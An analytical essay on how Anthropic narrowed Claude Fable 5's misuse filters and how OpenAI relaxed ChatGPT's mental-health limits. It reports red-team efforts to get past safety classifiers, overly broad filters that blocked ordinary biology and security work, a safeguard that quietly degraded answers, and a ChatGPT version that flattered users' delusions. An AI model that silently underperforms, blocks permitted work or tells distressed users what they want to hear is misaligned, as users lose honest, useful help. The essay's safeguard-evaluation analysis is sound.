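This happened to the third of the four filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Paid testers made 569,000 queries and found no method that got all eight questions answered in roughly the detail an unprotected model would give. If the queries were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be about one in 190,000. But expert testers outside the paid programme found such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort.

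Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring how much effort it takes to get past safeguards instead of a fixed miss rate. In their example, testers for a hypothetical developer try to get a set of harmful requests answered and record how long each success takes. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before spending that much time, and compares the risk with what it would be if the model had never been released. The estimate holds only if the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as the attackers. It also goes out of date as more people try to break the safeguards, so testing continues after release. The developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk crosses a limit set in advance.

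Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four methods that defeated the last-generation filter on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such method against the filter that reads questions and answers together, after 100 hours. One case is very little evidence, but hours of effort reflect the difficulty an attacker faces better than a rate per thousand queries does.

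A safety margin is also meant to protect against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks get only slightly past the filter, and that with a wide margin they reach material that was probably harmless anyway. If so, the same jailbreaks may reach something dangerous once the margin is narrowed. A test that uses only plainly worded harmful requests would not detect this. The developer would have to run known jailbreaks against the old and new filters and compare what gets through each filter.

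### Evidence about the harm itself

Even a precise miss rate doesn't measure what people could do with the answers they get. Evidence on that is scarce, partly because nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a safe substitute. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus-making task used a harmless virus that laboratories commonly work with.

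The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The only instruction they received was on safety, plus a short course on using AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that a filter is meant to prevent. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance. These precautions are reassuring because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI developers.

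The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

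The trial could have missed dangerous help from the models. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval ranges from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. If harm rises in proportion to attackers' success, the harm that AI adds would be nearly four times as great at the top of the interval as at the central estimate, and p* would be just over a quarter as large.

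The trial is still somewhat useful for deciding on a filter. Hong and colleagues note that AI models had been outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and a developer that relied on those tests alone might have put Ch too high for novices. In the laboratory, participants often got wrong genetic sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

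The trial is also dated. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as able to outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and to give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. A developer could fairly have cited the trial when setting a filter for the models tested, but the trial can't support loosening the filter on a much stronger model.

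## Claude Fable 5: filters set wide in June 2026, then narrowed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and changed its safeguards five times in the next three months. One change made a hidden safeguard visible, one made a filter stricter, and three loosened safeguards. Anthropic described each change publicly, but it published much more about how often its filters stop people than about what gets past them.

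### A quick launch behind wide filters

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Anthropic said in its launch post that models of this class could give attackers help with hacking and biology that they could not find elsewhere. It had kept an earlier model of this class from the general public since April. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

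Anthropic said the filters were stricter than ideal because it had tuned them to release the model "both safely and quickly". It diverted most requests in biology and chemistry because it wanted to release Fable "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, gives the same reason for putting coverage ahead of precision. In August, Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter.

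Anthropic had a biology filter because of the danger, but the filter was so crude because of the hurry. With earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It had some evidence of the danger. Before this launch, it paired six biologists with AI experts and asked them to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Six teams are very few, but the result is a reason to restrict help with advanced research. It doesn't justify blocking questions about symptoms, and Anthropic didn't claim that it did.

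Anthropic's wish to ship early made this safeguard tighter, although people usually expect commercial pressure to loosen safeguards. A developer in a hurry can release a model with a filter that misses too much or one that blocks too much. Anthropic chose the second, so the filter's mistakes affected its users rather than strangers. That choice also made a large loosening almost certain to follow, and any percentage later given for that loosening would be measured from a level the company had never thought right.

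Anthropic published fairly detailed tests of the cybersecurity filter at launch. The June system card reports that the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of hacking tasks, though only after 27 turns on average. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute got partway past the filter within days and was still testing when the model came out. The card has no matching section on how well the biology filter resisted attack.

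### What the filters cost users

A figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, most of whom don't ask about biology or hacking. Those who did had a very different experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent testers' attempts to score the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18%. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The gap implies that the safeguards blocked roughly two in five of the questions.

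These testers saw refusals where an ordinary user would have seen a fallback. For developers who connect to the model directly, Fable 5 blocks a flagged request by default and offers the weaker model only if they ask for it. A fallback costs much less than a refusal. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks and probably cost the model less than a point. (The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.)

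Anthropic's standard test of over-refusal shows almost none of this. With the classifiers running in the Claude app, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of Anthropic's sensitive but harmless prompts, the same rate as Opus 4.8. The test presumably doesn't count a fallback as a refusal, because someone who asks Fable 5 about proteins and gets a reply from Opus 4.8 has still received an answer. A developer could therefore widen or narrow such a filter a great deal without changing this number.

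Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question that triggered the filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of diverted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still judged Fable 5 the best model available. Constantin reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

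Security professionals complained too. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains them, told CSO that the filter had diverted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. When Anthropic published its categories of cybersecurity use in July, it listed incident response as a benign use that the classifiers are not meant to block. By that definition, at least some of the diversions Lee described were false positives.

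Outsiders could measure the false positives but had trouble tracking them over time. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous write-up, ran harmless academic questions through the model and counted how many the classifier blocked, using Opus 4.8 as a control. It opens with a warning that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without any change to the model. To compare the filter before and after a loosening, outsiders must have tested it before the change, and they usually don't know when a change is coming.

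### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests for help developing leading AI models. According to the original system card, as quoted by a reader on Hacker News, this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". The model would just be less effective at such work, for example at designing the systems that train a large model.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. The restriction also helps Anthropic against its competitors, and a section heading in the system card still refers to "competitive use safeguards". Either motive could lead to a stricter safeguard, so the restriction alone doesn't show that safety was the reason.

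The secrecy drew more anger than the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI. Other critics objected that the hidden restriction could interfere with benchmarking the model or with AI research in the public interest. Late on June 10, a day after launch, Anthropic agreed to have Fable 5 openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8, as it did in the other areas. The company conceded that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as quoted by Data Science Dojo. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick reversal but thought it did not fully repair trust.

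It's hard to call this a loosening, since users still didn't get Fable 5's full help with the work. The reversal matters more because outsiders can count fallbacks that come with a notice, but not answers that the developer has quietly made worse. The developer could also tighten or relax a hidden safeguard without anybody noticing. Anthropic replaced the description in the system card but recorded the replacement in a dated changelog, so readers can at least see roughly how the text changed.

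### Suspension, and a stricter filter in July

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after it learned that outsiders had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

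Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier that, according to Anthropic, stops the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this drawback but did not say how large it was. When the biology filter was loosened in August, Anthropic again gave a figure for the benefit but not for the downside.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong". This outside check is useful, but the public has seen only one phrase about it, in Anthropic's own post. Because that phrase covers both versions, it doesn't show how much the stricter filter added.

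By Anthropic's account, the marginal risk was close to zero, because its tests found that weaker models, including rivals' models, could do everything the outsiders had got Fable 5 to do. The company tightened the filter anyway, while its most capable product was offline and the government was reviewing the evidence. A stricter filter may still have been sensible, because a method that reaches only minor things at first might reach worse ones after more work. But the timing suggests that government pressure, like the hurry to launch, can lead a developer to widen a filter beyond what it thinks the evidence requires.

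Anthropic introduced the diagram it has since used to explain its filters in its June 30 post announcing the return. The diagram arranges requests from plainly harmless to plainly harmful and marks the boundary where the classifier starts to block. For earlier models, the boundary sits slightly inside the harmless part, and the strip between the boundary and the first ambiguous requests is the safety margin. For Fable 5, the strip is wider so that the filter misses fewer harmful requests.

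### Biology in August

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter so that it catches fewer harmless requests. The new filter lets Fable 5 interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

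The June diagram implies that a narrower margin should let more harmful requests through if nothing else changes. Anthropic says it also changed the classifier. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier, which it says is better at distinguishing benign requests from dual-use ones (those that could serve good or harmful ends).

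If that is right, Anthropic lowered the bar and improved the filter at the same time, and the improvement may have made up for the lower bar. We can't tell from the August version of the diagram whether it did. In the diagram, both the old and new boundaries stop short of the dual-use requests, so nothing dangerous gets through with either one. A real classifier makes mistakes on both sides of its boundary, and the diagram has no numbers.

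Anthropic has put a number on the benefit but described it in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. In September it said that the filter fires 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covers every biology request that the filter stops, including those it should stop, while the September figure covers only benign, elementary ones. The two could be nearly equivalent if almost all the requests that triggered the filter were elementary, but Anthropic hasn't published that breakdown or the share of biology requests that the filter diverted before or after the change.

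Only the quality of the filter can justify this loosening, because Anthropic did not lower its estimate of the danger. In the same announcement, it maintains that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Yet its only assurance about missed cases is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger", and "generally" could mean 99% or 85% of the time.

The company's longer reports don't fill the gap. Its August risk report came out a week after the change but covers its models only as of July 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, describes the biological safeguards as the same ones the company deployed with Fable 5, which is true of the August version but not of the launch version. The card devotes two sections to what the cybersecurity filter catches and how well it resists attack, but has no equivalent sections for biology.

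The model that answers flagged biology requests has also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, but the difference isn't large on every measure. On a test of virology knowledge in the September card, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the filters, scored 0.59. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 was slightly ahead. Anthropic is more worried about advanced research than about such knowledge, and its recent models have their own filters for bioweapons. Still, a fallback protects people only to the extent that the second model is worse at the dangerous task or refuses it, so a full account of the safeguard would include how the second model handles that task.

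### Cybersecurity in September

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with a looser cybersecurity filter. Anthropic also gives two versions of the 60% figure for this change. Near the top of its announcement, it reports 60% fewer false positives, but further down it tells Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These differ because part of the drop in interventions comes from the new rule on searching for software vulnerabilities. The old filter was often working as designed when it stopped such searches, so those stops were not false positives.

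The rule changed more than the announcement suggests. In July Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and it put such searches in its second most dangerous category. Weaker searches counted as low-risk, though the filter still blocked many of them. The September rule depends on which form of a program the user has. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which people write and read, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of what they are defending and attackers often don't. That is sensible but limited, because plenty of important software is open source, and an attacker can read its code as easily as a defender can.

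The September card contains better evidence for the new rule than the argument about source code. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model searches open-source programs for flaws and tries to exploit them. Without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 found at least a basic flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already allowed to search source code for any user. The new model was much better at exploiting flaws, with the top score on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5. So letting it search probably adds little to what attackers could already get, while letting it write exploits would add a lot. Anthropic allowed searching and kept blocking exploit writing.

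This marginal-risk argument is backed by numbers, but it has two weaknesses. First, the test counts any crash as a find, while the July rule was about the rare flaws that only top experts can spot. Second, the baseline is another Anthropic model. A company that loosens the safeguards on one model can cite that model when it loosens the next, and after a few rounds the total change is large even though each step looks harmless.

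Anthropic also published more about misses than it had for biology. It ran the classifiers on a set of harmful requests and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught essentially everything in it. The description doesn't include the number of requests. A test that one filter passes perfectly also can't show whether another filter is slightly better. In addition, a request that the rules now allow no longer counts as a miss.

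The tests against deliberate attack are more informative. Anthropic ran the same automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found them comparably robust, which is the closest thing in the public record to a comparison of misses before and after a loosening. Three outside organisations also tested the new filter. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without finding a method that worked across tasks. It produced working exploits in four sessions, but each time a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked the model 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and extracted useful information on none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones. By the 3/n rule, no successes on 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%,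 and a persistent human attacker might do better.

The evidence for the two loosenings compares as follows.

| | Biology, August | Cybersecurity, September |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in blocks | About 85% | About 60% per Claude Code session |
| Harmful requests caught by the old filter | No figure | 407 of 410 attempts in a June test |
| Harmful requests caught by the new filter | "Would still generally trigger" | Essentially all, in a different test |
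| Old and new filters under the same attack | No figure | "Comparably robust" |
| Outside involvement | Experts commented on the rules | Three organisations attacked the filter |

Anthropic also charted how often the old and new cybersecurity filters block defensive work in samples of real traffic sorted by another AI model. Fable 5.1's filters block much less of it than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's do. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

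### The rule on keeping data

The fifth change got less attention. At launch, Anthropic required all business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It wanted the data partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one conversation can miss, and partly to find false positives.

In September Anthropic announced a replacement in which large customers store the data on their own cloud systems and normally do any human review themselves. The replacement was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic removed the old safeguard for them before the new one was ready. These customers are businesses, which may well be less likely to misuse the model than anonymous users. But Anthropic gave no estimate in the announcement of how much misuse might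 go undetected in the meantime, and it presented the change as a response to customer feedback. Of the three loosenings, this one looks most like a concession to customers.

### Recalibration or relaxation?

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic recalibrated the filters based on evidence. It announced at launch that they were too wide and that it would narrow them, so it didn't invent the explanation after users complained. The August change was limited and left professional dual-use work blocked, at some cost to Anthropic, which sells to drug developers and researchers. The company also explained how it had rebuilt the classifier. Finally, although Fable 5's biology filter was much looser in August than in June, it was still strict compared with the narrow filters on earlier models.

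The early promise shows that Anthropic expected to loosen the filters, but it doesn't show that a narrower filter was ready by August 7. Anthropic planned to narrow them "as soon as possible", and commercial reasons can determine how soon that is.

Anthropic had several commercial reasons to narrow the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude in part because of the safeguards' interventions. Anthropic presented the September safeguards, alongside lower prices, as a response to customer feedback. The filters also hurt the model in published comparisons. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero whenever a safeguard was triggered. Its overall score was 17.1%, well below the 26.9% scored by Opus 5, a supposedly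 weaker model. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, and some of that gain may come from narrower filters rather than a better model.

But complaints can also point to a real fault, as Lee's did, so the customer feedback fits both explanations for Anthropic's decision.

Critics have a better argument in Anthropic's record of checking itself. In its August risk report, the company disclosed a gap in classifier coverage that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large-scale failure and lists the loosened biology filter among the year's other changes. The two articles show that Anthropic can be wrong for a long time about whether its biology filters are working, so its assurance that the new one would "generally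 trigger" is weak evidence. Neither article shows that the August filter misses more than the old one.

Anthropic could easily produce the missing figure. It says it verified that the new biology classifier still catches harmful and dual-use requests, so it presumably tested the classifier on a set of them. It could run the same set, along with known jailbreaks, through the June filter and publish the percentage each filter catches. Secrecy is a poor reason not to, since a percentage gives an attacker very little, and in September Anthropic published results of nearly this kind for cybersecurity. On the present evidence, the August change was probably right about everyday questions, because the June filter was blocking questions about protein. Only Anthropic is in a position to know how many dangerous requests the change also let through.

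## ChatGPT: relaxed mental-health limits and the plan for adult content

Anthropic narrowed its biology filter while maintaining that the danger was real. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead justified loosening ChatGPT by writing on X on October 14, 2025, that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He said that users would soon be able to have ChatGPT act like a friend if they wanted, and that from around December verified adults could get erotica, under a principle to "treat adult users like adults". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, Altman acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems.

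Altman made a factual claim, a claim about tools and a claim about values. To support the factual claim, OpenAI would have to show that ChatGPT was now harming fewer vulnerable users and would still do so after it relaxed the restrictions. For erotica, the tools have to include age checks, so OpenAI would need to report how often those checks mistake children for adults and adults for children. The claim about values, that adults should be treated as adults, depends on the other two because it doesn't cover a 14-year-old who passes for an adult and is much weaker for an adult in a psychotic episode.

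"Mitigate" can mean anything from a slight reduction to a near-cure, and OpenAI was still working on the problem when Altman used the word. He posted 42 days into a 120-day safety plan that the company had set out on September 2 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In late September, OpenAI was testing a system that passes emotional conversations to a more careful model, its head of ChatGPT wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025). It was also still building its age predictor, according to a safety document that OpenAI (2025) issued that October.

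### Adler's challenge

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, responded to Altman in late October in a New York Times essay. DT Next published an edited reprint, *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021, he recalls, his team found that a prominent customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce sexual fantasies, some of them about children or violent abductions. Players started some of these fantasies, and the model started others. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses that year.

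Adler says the company worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots and what volatile sexual exchanges might do to people who were already struggling, not about erotica itself. It had no tools for managing these risks, so it decided to wait.

Adler adds that he and his colleagues didn't want to be morality police. Altman used nearly the same words for the opposite purpose when he told critics that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The two men therefore largely share this value and disagree mainly about the facts. Age checks don't answer Adler's objection, since an adult can also become dependent on a chatbot.

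Adler had reasons not to take the company's word. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although Adler puts the cost of such a test at under $10 of computing. He also describes several suicides, including one by a man after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he called his "beloved". That case also suggests that a safeguard can do harm if it abruptly removes something a user depends on. On competition, he points out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines in early 2025, Altman called the new rival invigorating and promised to bring some releases forward.

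Adler wrote that if OpenAI believed it was ready for erotica, it should prove it. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety data. OpenAI had released some figures that week, but without a comparison with "rates from the past few months", in Adler's original wording as quoted by the newsletter Deepfake Watch.

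Quarterly reports would be far more useful than one snapshot, but they could still mislead. The share of users who show signs of psychosis might fall because ChatGPT responds better to them, or because they dislike the restrictions and leave. It might rise just because more people in distress turn to ChatGPT for help. The reports would also need to cover how ChatGPT responded and, if possible, how those users did afterwards.

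### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published its figures on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its staff had written detailed guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations and used them to retrain ChatGPT's default model. The new version went live on October 3, so Altman had some evidence when he posted 11 days later, but the public could not see it.

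| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad answers in real use, August to October | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Good answers on hard test cases, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good answers on hard test cases, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
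| Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The suicide figure counts people whose conversations explicitly indicate possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one column. An answer counts as "bad" if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guides, so bad answers may include clumsy ones as well as dangerous ones.

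AI models graded the hard test cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They belonged to a group of more than 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating real ones or giving advice.

### Do the figures support "mitigated"?

OpenAI's figures do support a narrower claim, that ChatGPT's answers to people in distress improved. Estimates from real traffic, automated tests and clinicians all indicate improvement over the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15. Anthropic published less than this about dangerous requests when it narrowed its biology filter.

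The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so a high score partly shows that the model learned what the company was testing. The test was also built from cases that earlier models had failed, which tends to favor a new model because it will often fail on different ones. On the new test for psychosis and mania, bad answers fell by about 90%. On two older tests of self-harm in the addendum, unsafe answers fell by less than half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI had been working on responses to suicide for longer and had already made the easier improvements.

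OpenAI reported a 65% fall in bad answers in real use without giving the starting rate. Among a million messages, about 500 would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If 20% of those used to get a bad answer, a 65% fall takes the number of bad answers from 100 to 35, but if 2% did, it goes from 10 to 3.5. OpenAI must have had the earlier rate to calculate the fall.

The two documents don't show whether fewer users were in distress than before, which was Adler's complaint. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. The clinicians are only a partial substitute for an outside check, because OpenAI recruited them and they worked with its guides. Neither document reports what happened to users. A better answer probably helps someone with delusions, but OpenAI did not measure whether users went on to see a doctor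 or depended less on the chatbot.

Even perfect figures of this kind would not have shown that OpenAI could safely relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, as Altman proposed, because they describe ChatGPT with its new safeguards in place. OpenAI would also have had to test the relaxed version, including a ChatGPT that behaves like a friend, since that behavior seems most likely to increase emotional reliance.

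One reasonable reply is that if OpenAI can now recognise people in distress, it can protect them and stop restricting everyone else. Suppose a detector catches 99% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of a million weekly users, 700 would have such signs. The detector would find 693 of them and also flag about 10,000 other people, so roughly 14 of every 15 flags would be wrong. But the safeguard would be better targeted rather than weaker, because about 989,000 people would avoid a restriction they didn't need and the system would miss only seven who did need it.

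It is unclear whether OpenAI has such a detector. The company acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it gives no rate for false positives or missed cases. In May 2026, OpenAI was still calling it a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. By then it was testing safety summaries to help ChatGPT do this. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so this kind of safeguard makes little difference to most people.

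OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard tests of future models, which partly lets the public track results from one model to the next. But in March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on hard self-harm conversations, though not in OpenAI's online tests.

### The adult-content plan stalls

OpenAI missed Altman's December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It still planned at that point to release a text-only version.

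OpenAI did so against the advice of its own experts. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a panel of advisers on the day of Altman's statement. When OpenAI briefed the panel on adult mode in January, all eight members objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, they expected unhealthy dependence and thought minors would inevitably get in. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". But the council can only advise, and by January Altman had already promised the feature in public.

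The age checks were not ready either. Altman had promised erotica to "verified" adults, but OpenAI relied on a model that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, rather than on identity documents. At one point the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that could have opened the feature to millions of minors, though not all of them would have used it. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. That is true, but OpenAI didn't say in its reply what error rate would be low enough for erotica. It could lower the 12% by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would shut out more adults.

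Engineers also ran into a problem that Altman may not have known about in October. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain. When the training data included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

On March 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything. Staff had questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the risk to its reputation outweighed the commercial gain, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar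 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the limits on erotic content still applied.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has also used age estimation to automatically move anyone it judges to be under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested this version and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas. This was an outside check on how ChatGPT treats teenagers after identifying them, but not on how many it fails to identify, which matters more for erotica.

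### What the delay shows about motive

A company that cared only about money might also have shelved adult mode. Investors saw "relatively small upside" in it, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That same week, it listed those lawsuits among the top risks to its business. It was also dropping other side projects, including its Sora video app. The age errors, the illegal content and the council's warning would have given a company that cared about safety reasons to stop too. Since both kinds of company would probably have delayed, the delay is weak evidence about which kind OpenAI is.

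The order of events suggests that safety was not the only motive. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after its advisers unanimously objected, and it attributed the March postponement to priorities. But the technical problems could have been mounting during those months, and nobody outside the company knows when it learned of each one.

Commercial pressures were also mixed in October. Axios said that the looser rules could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, and that Elon Musk's Grok, the most permissive of the large chatbots, already offered companions for sexual role-play. An observer quoted by Fortune (2025) thought OpenAI was operating "somewhat like a social media company". Altman denied that the more human-like personality was about "usage-maxxing". Five months later, concern for OpenAI's reputation was helping to keep the safeguard in place.

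Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the research partly because there was no hard data on how intimate chats affect users. If OpenAI had no such data in March 2026, it presumably had none in October 2025, when Altman gave a launch date. In fairness, he had used the word "safely" about relaxing the restrictions in general, and had defended erotica on the principle that adults may choose for themselves. But that principle does not establish whether a product will harm them, and OpenAI eventually decided that it needed to find out.

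The delay would have been more informative if OpenAI had stated a condition for ending it. For example, OpenAI could have named an acceptable rate of minors misclassified as adults, or a finding about dependence that would rule the product out. Outsiders could then later check whether it launched the product because it had met the condition or because the market had changed.

### Loosening on principle

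OpenAI was considering adult content well before Altman's statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* covered the idea in February 2025, when the company published the version of its Model Spec that embraced intellectual freedom. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version classed erotica and gore as sensitive content, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts. So the mental-health evidence in October at most removed an obstacle to an idea OpenAI already had.

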